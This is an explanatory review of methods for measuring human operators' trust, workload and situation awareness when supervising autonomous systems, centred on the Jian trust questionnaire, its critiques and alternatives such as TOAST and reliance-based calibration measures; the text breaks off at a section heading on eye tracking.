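# Human-factors assessment toolkits for autonomous systems: what existing methods measure and where they fall short

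## Operators, autonomous systems and what can be measured

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and of how to fit machines, tasks and training to what people can do. Part of the field deals with autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that carry out a task for some time without step-by-step human instructions. Examples include an autopilot, a warehouse robot and a program that works through a thousand documents overnight. Almost all of them have an operator, the person who uses the system, supervises it or can override it. An operator who trusts the system too much, has far too much or too little to do, or has lost track of events may fail when a human has to step in, so researchers measure these states. An instrument here means any fixed procedure for measuring them, such as a questionnaire, a test or a score from a sensor.

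### From doing the task to supervising it

An autopilot changes a drone operator's work from flying to supervising. Someone flying by hand watches the picture, moves the sticks and corrects for every gust. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists five steps in a supervisor's work, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: plan the task, teach the plan to the computer, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. A drone supervisor chooses a route, enters it, watches for trouble, takes the controls if necessary and improves the route for the next flight. One person can also supervise more drones than anyone could fly by hand. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) describes a simulator experiment in which a single operator supervised up to four drones, listening for alarms that signalled a drone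 was off its path or late for its target.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves the operator two kinds of task, "to monitor" or "to take over" (quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*). Hours of monitoring prepare operators poorly for taking over. The US Army had this problem with its Patriot air defence missiles, which have fired on friendly forces. According to Tsamados and colleagues, the Army admitted after an investigation that training standards were missing and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more dependable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

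### Trust, and whether the system deserves it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an operator's attitude that the system will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. This is the most widely adopted definition. Both conditions are necessary because an operator who has nothing to lose, or who knows exactly what will happen, does not need to trust the system.

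Reliance, which some papers call dependence, is the behaviour of using the system or following its output. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions, but one step does not always lead to the next. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to switch it on but have no time to do so. Another may distrust it but use it anyway because they have too much else to do.

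Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust under stated conditions. Lee and See sort its grounds into performance (how well the system does the job), process (how it does it) and purpose (why someone built it). Engineers can test much of this directly, but the operator has only an impression of it. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, argue that computer scientists have mostly studied actual trustworthiness while human-factors researchers have studied impressions of it, so the two sets of results rarely line up for the same task.

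Trust is calibrated when trust and reliance rise and fall with the system's actual performance across conditions. Wong and colleagues draw this as a graph, with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis, perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis and calibrated trust on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust. Lee and See give real cases of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

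An average can hide poor calibration. Suppose a drone holds its course on 95 of 100 flights in clear weather and 60 of 100 in fog, and its operator expects 80 in any weather. The operator's estimate looks about right overall, but it is too low for clear weather and too high for fog. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce small changes in trust. For the same reason, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, would measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than by kilometres driven. Someone who has only seen a car hold its lane on wide motorway curves knows little about how it behaves elsewhere, however many of those curves they have seen.

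### Workload, awareness and how the three states come apart

Mental workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, distinguish it from task load, the amount of work that the system requires. Two pilots can fly the same mission equally well while one has plenty of spare capacity and the other has almost none. Their scores differ only when the task gets harder. Effort also depends on what the pilot believes the task demands, so a pilot who has not noticed a threat may find the workload comfortably low.

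Situation awareness is, roughly, knowing what is going on. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, and her model still dominates the field. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, as when a drone operator sees that the altitude reading is falling. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, in this case that ice is forming on the propellers. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, in this case that the drone will not clear the ridge ahead. Each level builds on the one below, so an operator who missed the altitude reading is unlikely to foresee the collision.

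Trust, workload and awareness do not always change together. For example, an operator might supervise four survey drones for half an hour without any problems. Trust rises, workload falls, and the operator looks at the map less often, so awareness falls too. Then wind pushes one drone towards a restricted zone while its display still shows it on course, and the operator is unconcerned. When an alarm sounds, workload and awareness rise sharply within a minute and trust in the drone's navigation collapses, though the operator may still trust its battery gauge. A researcher who measured only workload would have found no sign of a problem in the minutes before the alarm.

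Harris and colleagues report that in simulated air combat, pilots with little awareness of the tactical situation had low workload and performed badly because they did not know that they should have been working harder. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on displays that show operators what an automated system is doing and why. These displays tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised the system or responded to its proposals, but the results varied with the task and the type of system.

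### Three families of measure

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) is the best survey of the older instruments for measuring trust. Kohn and colleagues searched three databases for work published between 1970 and June 2020 and got 41,923 results, most of them irrelevant. They kept studies that set out to measure trust in automation and tested the result statistically. They count 30 measures, although their tables list 29: 16 self-report, nine behavioural and four physiological.

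Self-report measures ask operators to rate their own state. They range from a single question to a 40-item questionnaire, cost little and fit almost any experiment. They also interrupt the task or, if given afterwards, depend on memory. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measure of any kind was a scale researchers had made themselves, often a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?", which makes results hard to compare between studies.

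Behavioural measures record whether operators follow the system's advice, leave it alone, take over, double-check its work or hand it a task, and how quickly they respond. Researchers can collect these data during the task, but it is hard to infer attitudes such as trust from them. Busy operators may accept a recommendation because they lack time to question it, and there is some evidence that operators with too little to do check the system more, regardless of how much they trust it.

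Physiological measures track signals such as eye movements, sweat on the skin, heart rhythm and brain activity. They can follow an operator from moment to moment without asking questions, but they need special equipment and training, and a faster heart rate may reflect stress or effort unrelated to trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend using eye tracking to support self-report and behavioral measures. They advise against relying mainly on heart and skin signals until researchers have validated them further, and suggest using brain measures largely to study how trust works.

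Kohn and colleagues link each measure to a part of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people in organisations. Questionnaires mostly measure how trustworthy the system seems and the operator's attitude. Behaviour shows the risk the operator is willing to take. A questionnaire and a record of reliance can therefore disagree while both are accurate.

The same three families cover workload. For situation awareness, researchers can also ask questions that have right answers. For example, they can freeze a simulator, ask the pilot where the other aircraft are, and compare the reply with the simulator's record.

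Researchers' reliance on self-report to measure trust has changed little since 2021. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) reports that it was the main trust measure in 24 of 33 studies (73%), compared with about 70% in an earlier review of work from 2011 to 2021. The questionnaires themselves have been examined more closely. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) ran the first comprehensive validation of the widely used 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and tested a short form for studies where 12 items are too many. Researchers also combine types of measure more deliberately. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of people judging an AI model's written reasoning, records whether they flag errors, whether they agree with the verdict and how much they say they trust the system. *Remotely seeing is believing* (2026) pairs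 self-report with behaviour and adds surveys before and after. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) also combines several types of measure.

### What makes an instrument good

Consistency is the degree to which an instrument gives stable results. For a questionnaire, researchers usually report alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. One trust questionnaire in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reached .95, which is very high. However, a high alpha does not show that the questions are about trust, since ten rewordings of "do you like this robot?" would also produce one. Stability over time is harder to judge, because a changed score a week later may mean either that the instrument is unstable or that trust has changed.

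Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers say it measures, and establishing it takes several kinds of evidence. Content validity means that the questions cover the whole concept; a trust questionnaire that asked only about a system's accuracy would leave out its purpose. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other measures of the same concept. Predictive validity means that the scores predict the outcomes they should, such as which operators will be slow to take over. A trust score that predicts reliance only weakly is hard to interpret, because the questionnaire may be poor or it may accurately measure an attitude that only partly determines what people do.

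A good instrument is also sensitive, meaning that its score changes when the operator's state does. Pina and colleagues describe a drone experiment that compared several alarm designs. Nobody missed a late arrival, and the number of missed course deviations did not differ significantly between designs, but reaction times did. If the researchers had counted only errors, they would have concluded that alarm design made no difference.

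Finally, the measurement should interfere little with the task. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the NASA Task Load Index, a six-item workload questionnaire, raised workload by 18%, while a single question measured workload just as well. However, researchers cannot calculate internal consistency for a single question, so they must justify it by other means. *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a classic handbook chapter by O'Donnell and Eggemeier, adds practical requirements such as equipment, and diagnosticity, which is the ability to show which kind of demand is causing the workload.

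Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds how many separate things a set of questions measures by looking at which answers rise and fall together across a large group of people. Suppose a survey has three questions on whether a system does its job and three on whether it cares about its users. If answers are closely related within each set but not between the two, the analysis will return two factors, and one average across all six questions would blur them. Each question also gets a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows a factor, with 1 as the strongest. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) reports a loading of 0.92 on "functionality trust" for a question about whether AI works well at what the user asks, and 0.87 on "human-like trust" for one about whether AI cares about our well-being. Some patterns in the answers come from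 the wording of the questions. Negatively phrased questions often form their own factor, which Walker and colleagues suspect reflects how people respond to negative phrasing rather than a second kind of attitude.

### What people mean by a toolkit

A toolkit is a collection of instruments with rules or software for choosing, administering and interpreting them, though people use the word for rather different things.

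A scale repository stores the questions, scoring and evidence for each scale. The tables in Kohn and colleagues' review provide some of this information. With a repository, researchers do not have to invent their own scale, but they still have to choose one.

Guidance documents explain how to choose measures. Walker and colleagues' checklist has researchers decide whether to measure an impression, an intention or behaviour, and whether one measurement of trust is enough or they need to follow it over time. Pina and colleagues propose weighing each measure's time and cost against how much it would add to the measures already in the experiment.

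During a session, a software platform can show questions on the screen at set moments, record clicks and sensor signals against one clock, and calculate the scores. It does not ensure that the questionnaire itself is good.

Pina and colleagues reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and found that they had regularly measured mission success and reaction times but neglected how operators divided their attention and how well people and machines worked together. They had also often collected several measures that gave the same information. They therefore proposed a rule of thumb, which is to take at least one measure from each of five classes: mission effectiveness, the machine's behaviour, the human's behaviour, the states that lead to that behaviour, and collaboration. Using many measures from one class wastes money and makes it more likely that one of them will show a difference by chance.

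## The Jian trust questionnaire and its successors

Researchers who want a ready-made trust questionnaire usually choose the 12-statement one that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey and the Jian scale. Jian's team started from the words people associate with trust, whereas many earlier questionnaires started from a theory of what trust consists of. Much of the later argument about the scale goes back to that choice.

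### From words to statements

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes the procedure. First, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what trust and distrust meant to them and judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The team dropped words that the students found irrelevant or ambiguous and added new ones from the written descriptions, leaving 96.

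Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or, in separate groups, to distrust. Some considered trust between people, some trust in automated systems and some trust in general. In all three cases, the words that people linked most closely to trust were the ones they linked least to distrust. The correlation for automated systems was −.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale, so distrust doesn't need a separate questionnaire.

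Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of 30 of the words in pairs, 435 in all. The team used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups. Deception, lie, phony and cheat, among others, became "The system is deceptive". Honesty, reliability, friendship and love all went into "The system is reliable". Familiarity was the only word in its group and became "I am familiar with the system".

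Five of the 12 statements express distrust. They describe the system as deceptive or underhanded, its actions as leading to harm, and the respondent as wary or suspicious of it. The other seven express trust. They cover the system's dependability, reliability, integrity and security, and whether the respondent is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

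Participants in the studies behind the Jian scale did not rate systems they had used, and the team did not test the 12 finished statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed a test: making an automated system worse to see whether people rated it lower and used it less. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales (2025) credit the 2000 article with 6 of 13 steps in good questionnaire design. They found no definition of trust, no measure of consistency and no test of validity.

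The correlation of −.95 also supports less than Jian and colleagues concluded from it. They calculated it across words, using average ratings from different groups of people. It shows that English speakers treat "honesty" and "deception" as opposites, but not that an operator who trusts a particular machine a great deal must distrust it very little. People often both trust and distrust a colleague who is excellent at half of the job.

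### Two operators with the same score

The 1998 report contains no scoring rule. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, describe the usual rule, which they trace to the 2000 article. Researchers reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then combine all 12 answers into one trust score.

Suppose someone who started supervising a warehouse robot this morning has no opinion of it yet and marks 4 for all 12 items. Reversing a 4 gives 8 − 4 = 4, so the total is 48 and the average is 4.0.

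The second has worked with the robot for a year. She knows it is excellent on dry floors and dangerous on wet ones. She marks 5 for all seven trust statements, which makes 35. On the five distrust statements she marks three 5s and two 6s. Reverse scoring subtracts each of these answers from 8, giving three 3s and two 2s, which add up to 13. Her total is 35 + 13 = 48, and her average across the 12 statements is also 4.0.

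A manager who saw only the two scores would treat these operators alike, though the first needs experience with the robot and the second needs someone to keep it off wet floors. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues make the same point in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) about a chatbot that writes good poems but gives inaccurate scientific references. A user who has learned this should score high on both trust and distrust, while someone who has never used a chatbot should score low on both. With a single score, researchers cannot tell active distrust from a lack of knowledge.

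### One scale or two

Several teams have used factor analysis to check whether answers to the Jian questionnaire reflect one factor or two. Wright and colleagues summarise the first attempt, by Spain and others in 2008, in which 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the questionnaire three times. Two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted their answers better than one.

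Wright and colleagues then pooled six US Army experiments in which people and a software agent looked for targets in a simulated environment. They analysed 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people and again found two factors, which together explained more than 71% of the variation in the answers. The statement about familiarity fitted poorly with the rest. Before the analysis they had removed questionnaires that looked careless, including those with the same answer throughout and those in which at least three distrust answers matched at least four trust answers. These rules would have excluded both warehouse operators. The analysis still separated trust from distrust, although the second rule probably made them look more opposed than they were by counting people who reported both as careless.

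The largest test is a preregistered experiment by Scharowski and colleagues with 1,485 US adults. Each participant watched two short videos, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The good vehicle drove through a city without incident, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5000. Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video, which gave 2,970 sets of answers.

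Scharowski and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers state in advance which questions belong together and then measure how closely that model reproduces the pattern in the answers. On a common measure of error, where they wanted a value below .06, the values were .157 for the one-factor model and .103 for the two-factor model. On a measure of fit that runs up to 1, where they wanted at least .95, the values were .887 and .952. The two-factor model was clearly better and met two of the team's three standards, but its error was still large.

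When trust and distrust were scored separately, average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 in videos where it answered correctly and 2.00 where it did not, while average distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the seven trust answers, average the five distrust answers without reversing them, and never combine the two scores.

An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), recommended dropping the statements about wariness and familiarity. Even without them, the two-factor model fitted adequately for only one of the four videos, the one with the bad chatbot. The 2025 version keeps all 12 statements, so researchers who followed the earlier advice have calculated slightly different scores from those who follow the later version.

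The two factors may also come from the phrasing, since all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this. Their best evidence against it is that, in the 2024 analysis, positive feelings while watching the video correlated .40 with trust and only −.14 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If distrust were the reverse of trust, the two correlations in each pair would be about the same size. However, the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words, so a general habit of agreeing with pleasant statements could produce some of the same pattern. A better test would phrase each idea both positively and negatively and check whether the answers group by meaning or by phrasing.

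### Three statements instead of twelve

McGrath and colleagues judged the total score more favourably. In each of their first two studies, 270 people read a description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The researchers varied how well the application performed in the first study and how honestly it treated its users in the second. The better systems scored 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. Scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations better than their age, education or general tendency to trust machines did.

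McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, with the "wary" statement falling between them. They kept the single score anyway because the phrasing might explain the second factor, a broader kind of trust might lie behind both, and the 12 answers were very consistent (alpha = .94).

The last argument is weak, because alpha can be high even when a questionnaire measures two things. If answers correlated at .7 within the trust set and within the distrust set, but at only .4 between the sets, a factor analysis would easily find two groups. Of the 66 pairs of statements, 31 are within a set and 35 are across sets, so the average correlation would be about .54. For 12 statements, that gives an alpha of .93, almost exactly what McGrath and colleagues observed.

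To build their short form, McGrath and colleagues ranked the 12 statements by how closely each correlated with the total score, how much it added to the scale's consistency and how well it predicted intentions. The top three were about whether respondents feel confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, some participants rated an assistant with the short form and others with the full scale. Both versions separated good assistants from bad ones and predicted intentions about equally well. The short form also picked up dishonest behaviour, although none of its statements mentions honesty.

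All three statements in the short form are about trust, so a researcher who uses it has no distrust score and cannot follow the advice of Scharowski and colleagues. The warehouse operator who knows about the wet floors would average 5 and look fairly satisfied. The selection method made an all-trust short form likely, since seven of the 12 statements in the total were about trust.

The two teams disagree mainly because they wanted different things from the questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues wanted a number that rises for better systems and predicts what people intend to do, and one score does that well when the systems are obviously good or obviously bad. Scharowski and colleagues wanted to know how many attitudes the answers reflect. Neither team tested the most informative case, a system that gives people good reasons for both trust and distrust. Until someone does, reporting two scores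 is safer because it takes no extra questions and preserves information that is lost in a total, which readers can still calculate themselves.

### The Chancey scale

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, asked whether the Jian scale measures the same thing as another established questionnaire. Eric Chancey and others adapted that questionnaire in 2017 to match Lee and See's three grounds for trust: performance, process and purpose. Chancey also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

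The data came from 129 undergraduates in four flight-simulator experiments, who tracked a target with a joystick while an imperfect alarm system helped them watch the gauges. Because the students rated the system more than once, a multilevel analysis separated differences between people from changes within one person over time. It found trust and distrust factors in the Jian scale and performance, process and purpose factors in the Chancey scale, but the two scales were only weakly related. Scores on the Jian trust statements modestly predicted all three Chancey factors, while scores on the distrust statements predicted none.

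In the original experiments, the two questionnaires led to different conclusions about the same students' trust. In one, students' Jian scores showed more trust in the alarm system when they had three tasks than when they had two, but their Chancey scores showed no difference. In another, a harder tracking task reduced trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale.

Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers should not build an argument on Lee and See's theory and then test it with the Jian scale. This is hard to reconcile with McGrath and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is a valid measure of trust in AI. The different study settings probably explain part of the disagreement. McGrath's participants read about systems that were strikingly good or bad, a contrast that almost any sensible questionnaire would have detected. Yamani's students all used the same kind of alarm system,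 with the same failings, so their ratings were less likely to correlate.

The same reasoning applies to an apparently reassuring result in the 2024 paper by Scharowski and colleagues, a correlation of .93 between the Jian trust statements and an eight-statement scale that Robert Hoffman and others had designed for AI. Hoffman's scale borrows from the Jian scale, though, and the correlation pools answers about very good and very bad systems. Hoffman's scale did fit a single factor well for nearly every video, so it is a reasonable choice for researchers who want one trust score and don't need to measure distrust.

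### Altered wording and uneven sensitivity

Researchers often change the Jian scale before they use it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that changing one component can easily undo a questionnaire's validation. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the publications that use the scale to study trust in AI alter the statements, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few then check whether the altered version still works. The validation studies also changed the wording. Scharowski and colleagues used "the AI", and the short form by McGrath and colleagues uses "the AI assistant".

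Replacing a noun may be harmless, but people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called. Other changes affect how the score is calculated. Some teams reverse the distrust answers and report one score, while others report two. Some drop the familiarity statement. An average of 4.8 may therefore not mean the same thing in two papers, even when both cite the 2000 article. The problem extends beyond this scale. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, describes a growing number of questionnaires whose validation varies greatly.

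The scale's sensitivity depends on how different the systems are. The video and vignette studies found large effects because they compared obviously different systems. The flight-simulator results show that small differences are harder to detect. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. If most operators already mark 6, the scale has little room to show a rise from justified trust to overtrust.

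*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) extends the question to teams of people and software. Its premise is that questionnaires written for trust between people, or for trust in automation, may miss what is specific to such teams. The Jian scale partly supports this concern. A software teammate may have to decide when to interrupt, what to pass on and which jobs to leave to others, and none of the scale's 12 statements covers these decisions.

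### A shorter test for defence systems

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit that advises the government on security, published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. They wanted, in part, to avoid statements such as "The system is deceptive", which attribute intentions to simple machines and which some operators disliked.

TOAST has nine statements, rated from 1 to 7. Four concern operators' understanding of what the system should do, its capabilities and limits, and how it carries out its tasks. Five concern performance, including whether the system behaves consistently, helps operators achieve their goals and rarely surprises them. The developers tested it with one military-affiliated and one civilian sample. Answers from both samples formed the same two factors, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related measures.

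Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested TOAST in a sorting game with 294 people recruited online. Participants sent full cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. They could sort each box themselves or leave it to an automated assistant called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% for the others. After this first phase, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the poor Helper and stayed about the same among people with the good one. Final scores did not correlate with participants' reliance on Helper. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, likewise found that aviators' trust ratings alone did not predict their use of automation.

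TOAST contains no negative statements, which removes the doubt about phrasing but means that it cannot measure distrust separately. It also has no statements about why someone built the system or whose interests it serves, the basis for trust that Lee and See call purpose. This omission matters little for a cartridge sorter but more for a program that recommends purchases. The understanding statements record only whether operators believe they understand the system, so someone who is confident but mistaken about its limits would score as highly as an expert.

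### What a rating leaves out

Operators usually fill in the Jian scale after a block of work, so one answer has to cover half an hour of changing opinions. A drone operator whose trust climbed for 25 minutes and collapsed in the last five will probably report the collapse. More frequent measurement has drawbacks too. In one of the six Army experiments that Wright and colleagues pooled, people filled in the 12 statements up to 22 times. The team discarded 101 of the 604 questionnaires across all six, mostly from that experiment, although some of those came from stand-ins for missing participants. The three-statement form makes repeated measurement more practical, but operators must still stop work to answer it.

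The statements also refer to "the system" without naming a task or a situation. The warehouse operator has to average over dry and wet floors to answer, and two operators may average differently. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, is developing questions for a particular machine and task. One describes an unverified email that appears to come from the company's IT team. Pilot results suggest that the added context makes answers easier to interpret, though some participants seem to have copied and pasted their responses. Such specific questions have to be rewritten for each new system, which makes studies harder to compare.

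A trust rating does not show whether the system deserves that trust. An average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale might be overtrust in one machine and undertrust in another, and there is no agreed way to convert such a score into a percentage of correct decisions. To judge calibration, researchers also need a record of how the system performed on the same task.

Porter and Fealing had a record of Helper's accuracy. In the second phase of their game, participants had to choose between themselves and Helper for four boxes at a time, and some mistakes cost up to 100 points. TOAST scores then fell even among people whose Helper was right 90% of the time, although Helper had not changed. The cause may have been the higher stakes or the loss of control over each decision. Without that record, a researcher could easily have concluded that Helper had got worse.

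## Behaviour and body signals in place of questionnaires

Researchers can record what operators do, where they look and how their brains respond without stopping the work to ask questions. These records can replace a questionnaire only if they closely track the state the researcher wants to measure.

### Reliance as a substitute for trust

Researchers most often replace trust ratings with measures of reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but researchers measure both in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a common version of this method, in which researchers treat how often users agree with a system as a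 measure of reliance and trust.

People can agree with a system often without relying on it at all. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 67.5% of questions and both wrong on 2.5%, so they will agree on 70% even if the person never looks at the system's answers.

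People's reliance on a system is only weakly related to their trust in it. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), describes an earlier version of the review in detail. She searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's annual conference, and kept papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by whether people switched the automation on or agreed with it.

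Patton lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, ranging from −.23 to .71, with an average of .15. At that average, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. The exact average is uncertain. Patton gives .13 in her discussion, and weighting the correlations by number of participants gives about .16. Some of the correlations also come from the same people, and the .71 comes from an experiment with only six participants. But no reasonable way of averaging them produces a strong relationship, so the US Army aviators whose trust ratings did not predict their use of automation were not unusual.

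Poor measurement can't explain much of this. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' consistencies. If trust ratings and reliance records both had a mediocre consistency of .7, a correlation of .15 would rise only to .21.

A more likely explanation is that people compare the system with themselves. In Patton's experiments, which used a simulated warehouse and a task of spotting hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. Two operators who trust a system equally can therefore rely on it to different degrees if one is more confident in her own ability.

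Trust and reliance look more closely related in experiments that vary the system's accuracy. In the six such papers that Patton found, both generally rose when the system improved. Patton and Wickens found that higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance, although this comparison depends on how ratings and rates of use are converted to the same scale.

These results are compatible with the low correlation because the results compare conditions, while the correlation compares people. A better alarm system can raise everyone's trust and reliance even if the most trusting people are no more likely to rely on it than the rest. If reliance rises after a system improves, trust has probably risen too, but one operator's rate of reliance is a very weak indicator of how much that operator trusts the system.

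### Measuring calibration

Reliance is more useful for measuring calibration, as long as researchers record it separately for each condition. Suppose a system that inspects road images for potholes is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, and the two conditions are equally common. An operator working alone is right 75% of the time in either. Ana relies on the system for every inspection in clear weather and 60% of those in fog, while Ben relies on it for 80% in both. Each relies on it for 80% of inspections overall, so only the separate figures show that Ana relies on it more when it is more accurate.

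Ana is right 90% of the time in clear weather. In fog she takes the system's answer 60% of the time and her own 40%, so she is right on 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 75% = 66% of inspections. The same calculation gives Ben 87% in clear weather and 63% in fog.

| | Reliance, clear | Reliance, fog | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 60% | 90% | 66% | 78% |
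| Ben | 80% | 80% | 87% | 63% | 75% |
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

Ana and Ben both rely on the system 80% of the time overall, but Ben is no more accurate than he would be alone. In this example, anyone who relies on the system equally in clear weather and fog is right 75% of the time, whatever the rate, because the system and an operator working alone both average 75%. Accuracy improves only when the operator relies on the system more in clear weather than in fog. Each 10 percentage points of difference adds 0.75 points of accuracy, so Ana's 40-point difference adds 3 points and the ideal 100-point difference would add 7.5.

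Ana's reliance in fog happens to equal the system's accuracy there. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it can look like good calibration. But an operator who is right 75% of the time should not use a system that is right 60% of the time, unless it saves time or effort that matters more than the extra mistakes. An operator who relied on the system 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, matching its accuracy in both conditions, would be right on only 77.25% of inspections.

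All of these figures assume that reliance does not depend on whether the system is right in a given case, and that the operator is equally accurate on the cases she keeps for herself. Real operators sometimes notice a bad answer. If Ana relied in fog on exactly the 60 inspections in every 100 that the system got right, and did the other 40 herself, she would be right on 90 of them instead of 66. To distinguish these two patterns of reliance, researchers need to record the system's answer, the operator's decision and the truth for each case.

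In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) report an experiment close to this example. Participants flew a simulated drone along a route and checked roads for potholes, either with the drone's automatic inspection or by looking at the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints, when its accuracy fell to 50%. Participants had been told that people doing the job by hand succeeded 75% of the time on average.

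Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from people's choices between a drone's automatic inspection and manual inspection, without asking about trust. They class a choice as overtrust if the person uses automatic inspection when manual inspection would be more accurate, and as undertrust if the person does the reverse. One group received no warnings when a storm came, but could see it, hear the thunder and read an indicator of the drone's accuracy. These participants inspected 15% of the checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% later in the storm, not a significant change. In another group, anyone who kept choosing automatic inspection saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea". Their manual inspections rose from 17% to 63%.

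The assumption behind Ana's and Ben's figures holds up fairly well here. At the late checkpoints, people were right on about 88% of manual inspections, while automatic inspection was right on 50%. Given these accuracies, the reliance rates alone predict an overall accuracy of 58% without warnings and 74% with the written message. The observed figures were 60% and 72%. People apparently did not pick out the cases that the drone got right, as one would expect when its answers were no better than chance.

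However, participants may sometimes have chosen the automatic inspection without trusting it. It took about 10 seconds, compared with 15 for a manual one, and they had to finish 22 checkpoints in eight and a half minutes, so some may have used it to save time even though they knew the drone was doing badly. Okamura and Yamada point out that people who saw the warnings switched to manual inspection despite the extra time, so speed was not decisive for them, but it may still have mattered to those who saw none. Of the 194 people recruited, 78 steered the drone away from the route and never finished, so the results cover only the 116 who could manage the controls.

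### Where people look

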